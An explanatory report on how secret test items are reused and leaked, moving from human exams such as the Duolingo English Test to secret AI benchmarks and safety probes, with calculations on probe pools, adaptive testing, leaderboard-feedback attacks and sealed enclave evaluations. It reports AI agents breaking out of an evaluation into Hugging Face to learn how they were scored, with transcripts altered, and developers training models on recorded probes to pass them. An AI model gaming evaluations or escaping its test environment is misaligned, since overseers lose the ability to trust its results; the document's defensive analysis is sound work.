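Most of the evidence on the Duolingo test's item bank comes from Duolingo's own employees. Outside researchers have mainly studied whether the test's scores predict how well students do at university.

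Isaacs, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the predictive validity of the Duolingo English Test*, studied students who entered University College London in autumn 2020. The 1,881 admitted with Duolingo scores did worse academically than those admitted with IELTS or TOEFL, two older English tests. But the groups also differed in makeup (about 73% of the Duolingo group were Chinese, compared with 55% of the IELTS group and 53% of the TOEFL group), and the pandemic disrupted everyone's studies. Isaacs and colleagues thought the test was still too little known to have attracted intensive coaching, so leaked questions are an unlikely explanation for the lower performance.

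Aston University in Birmingham later stopped accepting the test because students admitted with it were performing worse than others on their courses. A university spokesman told the newspaper *i* that there was no evidence these students were fraudulent, according to TOEFL Resources, a blog about English tests.

A more recent study by McGehee and Isbell (2025), at the University of Hawai'i, was more favourable. According to Duolingo's summary, the test predicted academic performance about as well as TOEFL and IELTS. This result would be surprising if most candidates had known the questions beforehand, but a few cheats would barely affect it.

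Lower grades can also have causes other than cheating. Cushing (2025), in *Testing Academic Language Proficiency*, argues that Duolingo's commitment to automated item generation and scoring limits how fully it can test academic English. ETS, which owns the competing TOEFL, published the report, but the concern is reasonable. A company that needs thousands of new items has a reason to prefer tasks that a machine can easily generate and score, even if longer tasks would give universities more information.

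A large bank also can't stop someone from taking the test in a candidate's place or feeding the candidate answers, since neither requires seeing the questions in advance. Duolingo tries to detect such cheating by comparing faces, analysing typing patterns and scanning candidates' ears for hidden devices.

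## Secret test sets for AI models: how they are reused today

Organizations that test AI models also reuse secret items. Epoch AI, a research institute, tests models on FrontierMath, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of difficult mathematics problems. MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses hidden safety prompts in its AILuminate benchmark. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tests models on visual puzzles and has published detailed rules for keeping some of those puzzles secret.

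A human candidate has to memorize or photograph a question to steal it. A commercial AI model usually runs on servers that its developer controls or rents, and testers send each question to those servers through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model). The developer can therefore save an exact copy of the whole test, and testers may use the same test on its next model a few weeks later.

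### ARC Prize's three levels of secrecy

In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) gives the number of puzzles, or tasks, in ARC-AGI-2, the version that ARC Prize released in March 2025:

| Set | Tasks | Who can see them | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
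| Public | 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | Anyone | Research and practice |
| Semi-private | 120 | ARC Prize, and potentially the companies whose models it tests | Scores for commercial models |
| Private | 120 | A few trusted parties | Final scores in ARC Prize's competition |

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It has 25 public games and 55 semi-private ones, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

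ARC Prize also guarded its tasks against the people who tested them. More than 400 people tried ARC-AGI-2 tasks in person in San Diego, on computers that ARC Prize had rented to protect the data, according to the conference organizer AI Engineer.

The private set, which *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) calls "strictly confidential", has the strongest protection. According to the paper, contestants submit their programs to Kaggle, a data-science competition website, which runs them for up to 12 hours on isolated machines, so no task has to leave those machines. Commercial models such as GPT and Claude can't take part because ARC Prize allows no internet access during scoring. The private set therefore measures only systems that fit on the competition's hardware, and the best of them scored 24% in 2025.

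Contestants see only their scores, but even scores reveal a little about the hidden tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams made 15,154 submissions in 2025, and that the semi-private set supplied the interim scores. A team could submit a program that skips every grid above a certain size. The drop in its score would show roughly how many of the hidden tasks the program normally solves have grids that large. This is a slow way to learn about a test, and a developer with the test questions in its server logs wouldn't need it.

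Isolation also limits what the tested system can do. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, judged in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July were mainly trying to understand how their evaluation was scored.

### Sending tasks to companies' servers

To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private tasks to outside servers. It requires every company to sign a zero-data-retention agreement, which forbids keeping the tasks. ARC Prize calls the set semi-private because it still acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time".

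It takes several other precautions:

- It turns off web search during tests, because a search query could carry a task onto the web.
- It checks the code of outside submissions for anything that records the tasks or contacts an unknown service.
- It rarely verifies a system that would send tasks to a company it doesn't trust.
- It declines to test some models, partly to limit how many parties receive the tasks.

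The policy doesn't mention inspecting a company's servers, so the main protection is the company's promise. That may be enough for a non-profit and a company that wants a verified score, but it would do little to reassure a tester who suspects the company of cheating.

ARC Prize has refused to test a model when it couldn't get that promise. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 under terms that let it keep all prompts and answers for 30 days. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests under those terms. It later listed scores for Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but didn't explain on its results page what had changed.

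It was also hard to tell which model was answering a prompt sent to Fable 5. Anthropic's software screened each prompt for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, then refused some of the flagged prompts and passed others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own programming tool, the switch appeared only in a separate log. Testing agencies have the same problem when someone else sits an exam for a candidate. Safety probes would be especially affected, because such a filter is designed to catch prompts about dangerous subjects.

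### How often the same tasks are used

ARC Prize's *Results* lists 38 entries from 14 developers between 9 June and 20 November 2026, an average of one every four days. All 38 include a score on ARC-AGI-2. Some entries cover several models, and ARC Prize often tests a model at several levels of reasoning effort, so there were probably more than 38 runs.

The results page doesn't list which set produced each score, but ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for its verified leaderboard. If these scores came from that set, each complete run used all 120 tasks, which gives every task an exposure rate of 1. ARC Prize would then be reusing a whole test form, as the College Board did with the SAT, except that ARC Prize has used its form dozens of times in half a year.

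Google and Anthropic each had seven entries in that period. Because the set is fixed, ARC Prize can't withhold tasks that a returning company has already seen. If a company secretly kept the tasks in June, it could have used them to train every model it released afterwards.

A stolen copy of a secret AI test set would probably spread less than a stolen SAT form, because an AI company that kept the tasks would have little reason to share them with competitors.

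ARC Prize's main rule for replacing test sets is to release a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Its policy doesn't limit the number of runs or set a date for withdrawing an old set. In November 2026, it was still publishing scores on ARC-AGI-1, 20 months after releasing ARC-AGI-2.

### Would a leak show in the scores?

ARC Prize compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so ARC Prize treats a shrinking gap between the two scores as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked.

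This check would miss a small leak. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each ARC-AGI-2 task. Its score on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of 6.3 points. (The variation is smaller if most tasks are either very easy or nearly impossible for the model.) If its developer secretly trained it on 12 of the 120 semi-private tasks, the model would solve about five more of them than before and its score would rise by 4 points, which could easily happen by chance.

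The check also stops working when models score close to 100%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026. Its public score could be at most 1.5 points higher, so the gap would have been small whether or not anything had leaked.

### Preparing for a test without seeing it

Developers can also get around secrecy without obtaining any hidden tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a simple method. The developer asks a model to invent tasks similar to the public ones and solve them, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the successful reasoning, and repeats the cycle. After training on millions of tasks, the model has probably practised something close to many of the hidden ones. The invented tasks are item clones like those in the Duolingo example, but here the candidate makes them.

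The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a test of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt showed the grids as numbers, without mentioning ARC or saying which number stood for which colour, but the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. This suggests that the model was trained on a lot of ARC material. The result doesn't show that any hidden tasks leaked, because the public tasks use the same colours.

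Similar questions arose in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3, two weeks after ARC Prize had listed 8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format had become public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, another private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than Fable 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This could be because Opus 5 was trained for ARC-AGI-3's format, or because the two benchmarks measure different skills.

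Scores on public games are even weaker evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) tested AI agents on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, and some came close to a perfect score. The researchers had removed the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model could still recognize a game from how it looked or behaved, so they concluded only that the public set had become too easy.

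The ARC Prize Foundation makes its hidden games clearly different from the public ones. It also requires the games to differ from each other. Two games are probably too similar if one program can solve both and is less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Making the public tasks different from the hidden ones makes practice less useful but leaks harder to detect. When the two sets are alike, a model should get similar scores on both, so a large difference may indicate a leak. ARC Prize accepts outside submissions on ARC-AGI-2 if the two scores are within 3 points of each other. On ARC-AGI-3, where the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, it allows a difference of up to 15 points.

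### A medical exam bank sent to 35 models

A study in China showed language models questions from a secret item bank that a testing agency uses to test people. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the 2,815 questions of a national competency test for medical undergraduates. The questions weren't public, so models were unlikely to have seen them in training. More than 40,000 students had already answered them, so there were reliable statistics for each question.

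Each of 38 models answered all 2,815 questions in the bank and also took an adaptive test, which stopped once the ability estimate was precise enough. The adaptive tests used an average of 37 questions, and their ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full bank.

The researchers ran only three of the models on their own machines and reached the other 35 through APIs, so the API companies received the entire bank, many of them more than once. Zheng and colleagues report no agreements about whether the companies could keep the questions. Eighteen of those 35 models were open-source, and some were small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so part of this exposure was avoidable.

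The researchers didn't send the answer key, but the models could largely reconstruct it. OpenAI's o1 answered 90.7% of the questions correctly. A company that kept the questions and its model's answers would have a better key than many exam harvesters compile.

The most direct risk is to later tests of AI models. If a company trains its next model on the saved questions, testers can no longer use the bank to measure what that model knows about medicine. Medical students would benefit only if the questions leaked outside the company, for instance if an employee copied them or a chatbot trained on them repeated them to a user. The study provides no evidence that either has happened.

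Using only the adaptive test would have exposed far fewer questions. The 35 full runs through APIs sent out about 98,500 questions, counting repeats, while 35 adaptive tests of 37 questions each would have sent out about 1,300. The researchers needed the full runs to show that the short test works. Another agency could rely on that result and never send out its whole bank.

Even then, the strongest models would probably see many of the same questions. The adaptive test had no exposure cap, and its hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44, while the best model had an ability of 2.25. The software would therefore keep choosing from the few questions that were most informative for very strong candidates. An overall cap like the US military's would do little to prevent this.

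Zheng and colleagues warn that their test measures medical knowledge and can't establish that a model is safe. They suggest that future versions include a compulsory set of safety questions, and that failing the set could end the test. Every model would then see those questions, so the items that matter most for safety would also have the highest exposure rate.

### An adaptive test built from public questions

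Researchers mainly use adaptive tests for AI models to save money. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks. The main risks it identifies are poor coverage, inaccurate estimates and delays, because an adaptive test must wait for each answer before choosing the next item.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also measured exposure and overlap. Its method, ATLAS, starts with the item whose difficulty is closest to the middle of the scale, then picks each later item at random from the five most informative ones left. It stops once the estimate is precise enough, but always uses at least 30 items and never more than 500.

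Li and colleagues say that average exposure stayed below 12%. Test overlap ranged from 11% to 24%. These are the results for their strictest precision setting (the ARC in this table is an older set of science questions and has nothing to do with ARC Prize):

| Benchmark | Items in the bank | Average test length | Length divided by bank size | Reported average exposure | Test overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
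| WinoGrande | 1,045 | 70 | 6.7% | 8.2% | 18.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 627 | 48 | 7.7% | 7.9% | 17.3% |
| HellaSwag | 5,600 | 41 | 0.7% | 3.9% | 11.3% |
| GSM8K | 1,306 | 70 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 21.3% |
| ARC | 839 | 89 | 10.6% | 11.2% | 19.2% |

The 12% figure is an average, and ATLAS does not cap the exposure of any item. Every model gets the same first item, as in the simplest adaptive tests for people.

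For HellaSwag, Li and colleagues report a mean exposure rate of 3.9%, but dividing test length by bank size gives 0.7%. Most likely, they averaged only over items that appeared at least once, which would mean that ATLAS used only about 1,060 of the 5,600 HellaSwag items. An evenly used bank of only about 360 items would produce the same overlap of 11.3%.

Low exposure can't protect the items in ATLAS, because they come from five public benchmarks and Li and colleagues have also released the item banks. A developer can download and train on every item, including those that ATLAS never selects. For ATLAS, a low exposure rate means only that a model answers few questions in each test.

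The method could help protect a secret bank, but the tester would first need statistics for every item. Li and colleagues took theirs from a public leaderboard, where thousands of models had answered all the questions. Collecting the same data for a secret bank through APIs would expose the whole bank before the first adaptive test. A tester could avoid this by trying the items on people, as the Chinese exam authority did, or on open models run on the tester's own machines.

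The statistics also become less accurate as models change. When Li and colleagues measured the ARC items with models released before May 2024 and then tested newer models, the average error in the ability estimates rose from about 0.08–0.12 to 0.13–0.16. A tester would therefore have to repeat the tryout periodically, which exposes the bank again unless it stays on the tester's machines.

### Sealed tests and renewal

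PeerBench, a 2025 proposal, would combine sealed tests with rolling renewal, in which new items keep replacing old ones. How much this helps depends on how many items change between tests. If a developer has saved the whole previous test and the tester replaces a quarter of it, the developer's next model may already have been trained on 75% of the items in the new test. To bring that share below 10%, the tester would have to replace more than 90% of the test each time.

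Testers can also limit what they reveal through scores. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for how well AI agents protect private information on a user's screen, publishes only overall scores for its private set. Its developers run each test with fixed software and settings and record the model's name, the time and any failures. They also remove private items when someone withdraws consent for their data, and log these changes publicly.

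These rules make the scores easier to audit, and contestants can't work out individual answers from an overall score. But the developers send the private items to a server chosen by whoever requests the test, and that person could save every item.

### Retiring a benchmark

Testers may have to retire a benchmark for reasons other than a leak. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software-repair tasks, after an audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks and that many of the audited tasks had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Secrecy would have helped keep the tasks out of training data, but it would not have fixed the tests. It can also make faulty tests harder to find, because fewer outsiders can check them.

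FrontierMath had faulty items too. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all its problems and released a corrected version in June 2026. The hardest section now has 43 problems, down from 50 at launch. A correction after launch makes it harder to compare new models with old ones, unless the tester can rerun the old models or rescore their answers.

A benchmark can also stop being useful because models improve. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. On 17 November, it listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. Even if none of the benchmark's games had leaked, they could no longer distinguish between the best models. If new versions come out yearly, the next one wouldn't arrive until about March 2027.

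A safety test doesn't become useless in quite the same way, because everyone hopes for a perfect score. The tester may want to keep using the same probes to check that later models still behave safely. But each reuse gives the developer another chance to record the probes and train its models to pass them, which makes a perfect score harder to interpret.

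## How often a limited pool of secret AI safety probes could be reused

A *safety probe* is a prompt or task that a tester gives an AI model to see whether it behaves dangerously or breaks a stated rule. Suppose a verifier holds 400 secret probes and uses 40 in each test, the same numbers as in the exam examples. The *tested party* is the developer or state whose model the verifier tests. The calculations below are illustrations, not estimates for any real verifier.

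People who steal exam items usually work in groups, with each person remembering part of a test. In the GRE example, 20 harvesters recovered 64% of an evenly used pool. A tested party that saves its model's inputs doesn't need a group, because it has a permanent copy of all 40 probes after one session.

### Ten fresh tests

If the verifier draws every test at random from the whole pool, a party that records everything has seen a share $1-0.9^s$ of the pool after $s$ sessions:

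| Session | Unseen probes in the test, on average | Share of the pool seen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 10% |
| 2 | 36.0 | 19% |
| 5 | 26.2 | 41% |
| 10 | 15.5 | 65% |
| 20 | 5.4 | 88% |

The verifier could instead use each probe once. The pool of 400 would then supply ten tests made up entirely of fresh probes, and no fresh probes would remain. Drawing probes at random does not increase the total number of fresh probes available, because each probe can be new to a recording party only once. Ten random tests leave about 140 probes unseen because they contain only about 260 fresh probes and fill the other 140 places with probes the party already has.

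An exposure cap is therefore little help, because the developer needs to see a probe only once. The exam rule of withholding every item that a returning candidate has already seen does carry over. The verifier has to apply it to the developer rather than to each model, because the developer can train its next model on the probes shown to the last one.

Scale AI, a US data company that ranks language models on private prompts, allows a model in the ranking only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. It makes exceptions for major launches if it thinks the risk is low, even when the developer may have seen the prompts in its API logs. It then greys out the model's entry and notes the risk.

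Rotation doesn't help against a party that records the probes either. Resting a pool of exam questions works when buyers of leaked questions lose interest in an old list, but a server log is just as useful after two years. Adaptive selection would make later tests weaker, because it would use up the most informative probes in the first few. A verifier with a single-use pool should spread those probes across all ten tests.

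ARC Prize published seven entries each for Google and Anthropic in less than six months of 2026. At that pace, a verifier that used a new test for each entry would run through a pool of ten for either company in about eight months.

### When tested parties share probes

Suppose five states sign an agreement, and the verifier tests each of them twice a year. If the states keep what they record to themselves, the verifier can show each state all 400 probes once, and the pool lasts five years. If they share everything, the pool is enough for only ten tests across all five states, so it lasts one year.

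A verifier that doesn't know whether the states share probes with each other could give each state its own 80. That is safe in both cases, but it exhausts the pool in a year, just as it would if the states were known to share.

Rival states have a reason not to share probes, since that would help a competitor cheat, but allies may not have that reason. A state could also publish the probes it has seen to spoil the verifier's tests of everyone else, and the verifier would then have to assume that every party had seen them.

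### What a clean result proves

Single use protects the meaning of each result, but a test of 40 probes can't prove very much. If a model fails in a share $p$ of the situations that the probes represent, it gets through $n$ fresh probes without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

$$p_{95}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Fresh probes, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
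|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.75% |

The tenth random test has about 15 fresh probes, so the party's model could pass all of them and still have a failure rate of 18%. It may also pass the 25 reused probes, but those passes add no evidence if the party has trained it on them.

The verifier needs 299 fresh probes without a failure to show that a failure rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. The whole pool is enough for only one test at the 1% threshold. These bounds also hold only if the probes are a random sample of the situations that matter, which is doubtful for a pool written by a small team.

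Exam methods for shortening a test don't solve this. Li and colleagues, who built an adaptive test for language models, discard items that more than 95% of models get right, because these items barely distinguish between models. A safety verifier can't discard probes on that basis, because most models may pass a good safety probe and the verifier is looking for the rare failure.

Using each probe only once also removes the anchor items that make exam forms comparable. The verifier can divide the 400 probes at random into ten tests, so that no test is harder than another on average. But the difference between two 40-probe pass rates of about 70% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, so an apparent improvement from 70% to 80% could easily be chance.

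### Catching a model trained on the probes

Licensing boards look for cheating by comparing results on old and new items, and a verifier could do the same. Suppose a model passes 90% of the probes its developer has seen and 70% of fresh ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% significance level, the verifier needs about 62 probes of each kind, and the fresh ones would fill more than one and a half tests. The tenth randomly drawn test, with about 25 used probes and 15 fresh ones, would detect the gap less than 40% of the time. Detecting a gap between 90% and 80% takes about 199 probes of each kind, which would use up half of the pool's probes as fresh items.

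Response times can reveal preknowledge in people but are much less useful for models. A model's response time depends on its hardware, the number of other users and the length of its answer, and the developer can change all of these or add a delay. There is also no group of uninformed models on the same machines to provide normal response times for comparison.

Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato point out in *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) that questioning a closed model from outside cannot establish that it never trained on the test items. A truthful test report must therefore often list the model's exposure to those items as "unknown".

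A model trained on a probe may pass it without being any safer. For example, it may refuse one request for a poison recipe but still answer a similar one. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same problem with ordinary benchmarks. The researchers trained variants of T5, an older language model, on nine scenarios from the HELM Lite benchmark and tested them on the one left out. They concluded that selective exposure to a benchmark can produce strong leaderboard scores without meaningful generalization.

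Training on probes makes a model safer if it teaches the model to refuse every dangerous request of the kind being tested. Such a model will also pass fresh probes, so the verifier needs fresh probes to find out whether the training had this effect.

### Sealed tests

The pool would last far longer if the party could not record the probes at all. This is possible in principle with a *secure enclave*, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it. The party loads its encrypted model into the enclave, the verifier loads its probes, and only the agreed result comes out.

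*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports a pilot by a group that included Google, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and MLCommons. The group tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter models, on some of MLCommons' private AILuminate prompts. The model ran in an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip, and the method is meant to hide the prompts from Google and the model's weights (the numbers that define it) from the testers. The group believes it was the first to protect both a frontier-class commercial model and a closed benchmark in this way.

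Earlier proposals mostly protected the developer. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that several let the model's owner see the whole audit or required the owner to approve the audit's code. In one earlier enclave trial, the testers could see the model's architecture but not its weights.

The pilot doesn't show whether a distrustful state could rely on such a test. The enclave ran on Google's own cloud service, so the tested company also operated the machines. A state with physical control of the hardware might try to break the enclave or tamper with the chip before anyone uses it.

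For large models, *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes testing a quantized version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The enclave produces a record linking this version to the full model, which the developer can then deploy. Testing the quantized version may be good enough for average scores, but it's riskier for rare failures, because the two versions could differ in exactly those cases.

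Even perfect secrecy prevents only one of the five kinds of test contamination that Angulo and colleagues describe. A model's training data may still include the documents used to write the probes, the later outcome of an event in a probe, or many tasks with the same pattern. An AI agent with tools may also find the answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues want testers to record this last problem for every run, since it depends on what a particular model did. They add that transcripts aren't sufficient evidence if an agent breaks out of its test environment, because transcripts were altered in the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face.

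### How much a score gives away

If the seal works, exposure no longer uses up the pool, so the verifier can run all 400 probes every time. The pool still becomes less useful with repeated scoring, because the party learns its result each time and can use it to adjust the next model.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple way to bound how much reuse raises the chance of a misleading result. If the feedback so far could have taken at most $2^k$ different forms, that chance is at most $2^k$ times what it would be for a model chosen without any feedback. This is because each possible history of results leads the developer to submit one particular model, so at most $2^k$ models could produce a misleading result by chance.

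Take a model that fails 5% of the time. It passes all 400 probes with probability $0.95^{400}$, or about one in 800 million. If the party has already received 25 pass-or-fail verdicts, the bound is $2^{25}$ times as high, or 4%. Telling the party the exact number of failures gives away much more, because there are 401 possible answers each time. These are the numbers of tests for which the bound stays below 5%:

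| What the party learns from each test | Model that fails 5% of the time | Model that fails 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 26 tests | 8 tests |
| Exact number of failures | 3 tests | 1 test |

The verifier should therefore reveal as little as possible. The calculation assumes that the probes are a random sample and that the party learns nothing else. A running time, an error message or a remark by a tester would count as extra feedback.

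Dwork and colleagues also describe a procedure called Thresholdout, which answers questions about a hidden data set. For a safety verifier, it would work like this:

1. The verifier publishes some practice probes from the same source as the hidden ones.
2. The party submits a model, and the verifier calculates its pass rate on both sets.
3. If the two rates are close, the verifier reports only the practice rate. The party learns that its model did about as well on the hidden probes, and nothing more.
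4. If they differ by more than a threshold, the verifier reports the hidden rate with some random noise and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the verifier stops answering.

With $m$ questions, a budget of $B$, a permitted error of $\tau$ and a failure probability of $\beta$, the procedure works if the size $n$ of the hidden set is of the order of

$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}$$

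The number of questions appears only inside logarithms, so a large hidden set can be used to answer very many questions, as long as few of them use up the budget. But "of the order of" leaves out large constants. With the proof's constants, answering ten questions to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about a million hidden probes, even with a budget of one. Sharper proofs could reduce that number, but a verifier with 400 probes can't rely on this guarantee.

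In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied online competitions in which teams submit many entries and see a score for each. Their method announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. If the margin is 2 points and the best score so far is 80%, a team sees 80% for an entry that scores 81%, and 84% for one that scores 84%.

With $k$ entries and $n$ hidden items, the error in the best score is then at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. No method can do better than about $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$. If the organizer announces exact scores, the error can grow as fast as $\sqrt{k/n}$.

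An attack on exact scores shows where that error comes from. Suppose the hidden answers are 400 yes-or-no labels. A team submits 100 random lists of answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The combined list would score about 61%, but it would get 50% on new questions because the answers were random. When Blum and Hardt ran this kind of attack on 4,000 simulated labels, the exact scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed close to the truth. On 1,785 real entries from a photo-rating competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary method.

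The theorem is again of little use for a small pool. With 400 probes and ten entries, it guarantees the best score only to within about 45 percentage points. Another weakness of the Ladder as a safety test is that it reports the best result so far, so a party that submits a more dangerous model receives the old score again. The verifier would see the real result but could not object without revealing it.

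A test can be reused fewer times when the parties being tested pool their feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one competitor has $M$ accounts, the Ladder needs about $M$ times as many hidden items. By the same reasoning, testing five states that share their results would require about five times as many probes.

Reporting more detailed results can also require more hidden items. Safety testers often want separate scores for different hazards, such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Allouah and Duchi (2026) proved in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the number of hidden items needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of $\sqrt{k}$.

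They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. Each entry used a random rule to choose which of two models would answer each question, and the final entry combined the most successful rules. The attack needed no knowledge of the questions, so it could also work on a secret test. The final entry ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 49% of trials when the attacker saw only new overall records, and in 95% when the attacker saw scores for each task.

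Those attacks took between 2,048 and 32,768 entries, far more than a verifier would allow a state to make. Experience with ordinary developers is also more encouraging than the theory, though most of them weren't trying to deceive the tester. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers built new versions of heavily used test sets. Models scored lower on the new versions, but most of the improvements from one model to the next remained. One reason may be that models trained on the same benchmark often make similar predictions, which leaves less chance variation to exploit, as *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) explains.

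### Would the party use what it records?

The case for using each probe only once depends on the assumption that the tested developer will keep the probe and train on it. Some developers surely honour their agreements not to keep test prompts, and others may keep the prompts for a while but never train on them. A verifier that treats every probe as lost after one session may discard probes that would have worked for years.

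The appropriate level of caution depends on the parties involved. A regulator that can inspect a company's records might accept using a probe a second or third time. Rival states could be enormously tempted to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers states that spend billions of dollars on AI projects and potentially billions more on defeating verification. Such a state could record 40 prompts at almost no expense.

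The verifier might also hide the probes among ordinary users' prompts. An exam harvester always knows which questions are on the test, but a company with millions of users may not know which prompts come from a tester. If the verifier sends its probes from ordinary accounts over several weeks, the party can't tell from its complete log which 40 prompts to study. This works only for models that the public can use, and the party's own safety filters may still flag the probes.

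Reuse is safer while the model stays the same. A party that records a probe can't use it to change a version of the model that it has already finished training, so the verifier could repeat the probe on that version. The verifier would have to confirm that nobody had replaced the model or put a filter in front of it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that could check which model is answering while keeping the probes secret. Its reason for secrecy is that a developer might train a model to behave safely only on the tasks in the test, and the same concern applies here.

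### Rewording old probes

A verifier could try to keep a probe usable for longer by changing its wording, names or setting. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 ways of doing this on five public benchmarks. They trained ten language models on the original questions and then gave them the altered ones.

One study judged methods of altering benchmark questions on two measures. The first was fidelity, meaning that a model that hasn't been trained on the originals should get the same questions right and wrong as before. The second was resistance, meaning that training on the originals shouldn't change which altered questions a model gets right. No method was significantly more resistant than leaving the questions unaltered on every one of the five benchmarks, and none did well on both measures. Light changes such as synonyms keep a question's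 meaning, so a model trained on the original may still recognize it, while heavier changes can turn it into a different question.

*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even if a developer removes the exact test questions from its training data, paraphrases, fragments of solutions and records of discussions may still lead a model to the answer.

Variants can still provide some evidence. Suppose that training on the original is enough to pass a variant in 60% of cases, and that the other 40% work like fresh probes. If a model passes 40 such variants, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 18% (7.2% divided by 0.4), the same as with 15 fresh probes. The verifier would need to know the 60% figure, which it could estimate by training an open model on some retired probes and testing that model on their variants.

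### Test centres and courts between states

Exam agencies have moved candidates into test centres and taken people who harvest questions to court, but neither remedy has a ready equivalent between states. No court could send marshals into another government's data centre, and a state that had copied the probes would probably not agree to pay damages.

A sealed computer would be the nearest thing to a test centre, but the states would have to agree on where to put it. The tested state won't want to send its model's weights to a rival's building, and the verifier won't want to load its probes into a machine that the tested state built and guards. A neutral site, or chips that both sides have inspected, might satisfy them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, found that researchers had proposed many verification methods but had not yet examined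 many of the practical questions in detail.

States have other penalties, such as imposing sanctions or leaving the agreement. But they would first need convincing evidence that the other side had cheated, and a suspicious difference between results on 25 used and 15 fresh probes wouldn't provide it.

### When to retire a probe, and what a new one costs

For an unsealed test, once a party has seen a probe or may have received it, the verifier should stop counting that party's passes on it as evidence. For a sealed test, the verifier can limit how much feedback it gives and retire the whole set of probes when it reaches that limit. If a probe may have leaked from the verifier's own office, the verifier has to retire it for everyone, even if no one has used it.

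Retired probes are still useful because a model that fails a probe its developer has had for a year probably has a real problem, although a pass no longer means much. The verifier can therefore begin each test with retired probes and save fresh probes for the models that pass. Starting with retired probes uses up no fresh ones and gives the verifier some of the used-probe results it needs to look for cheating.

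Using each probe only once may also cost less than exam agencies' experience suggests. Sun and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions written by experts, cost over $120,000, or about $270 per question. At that price, a fresh test of 40 probes would cost around $11,000. At the SAT's estimated $5,900 per question, it would cost $236,000. That is still a small sum for a state worried about a rival's AI.

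Good safety probes could cost much more than either. A task for an AI agent may need a realistic computer system to work in, and a probe about biological weapons needs writers with rare and sensitive knowledge. Each additional writer could also leak the probes, as three experts allegedly did with the NEET questions.
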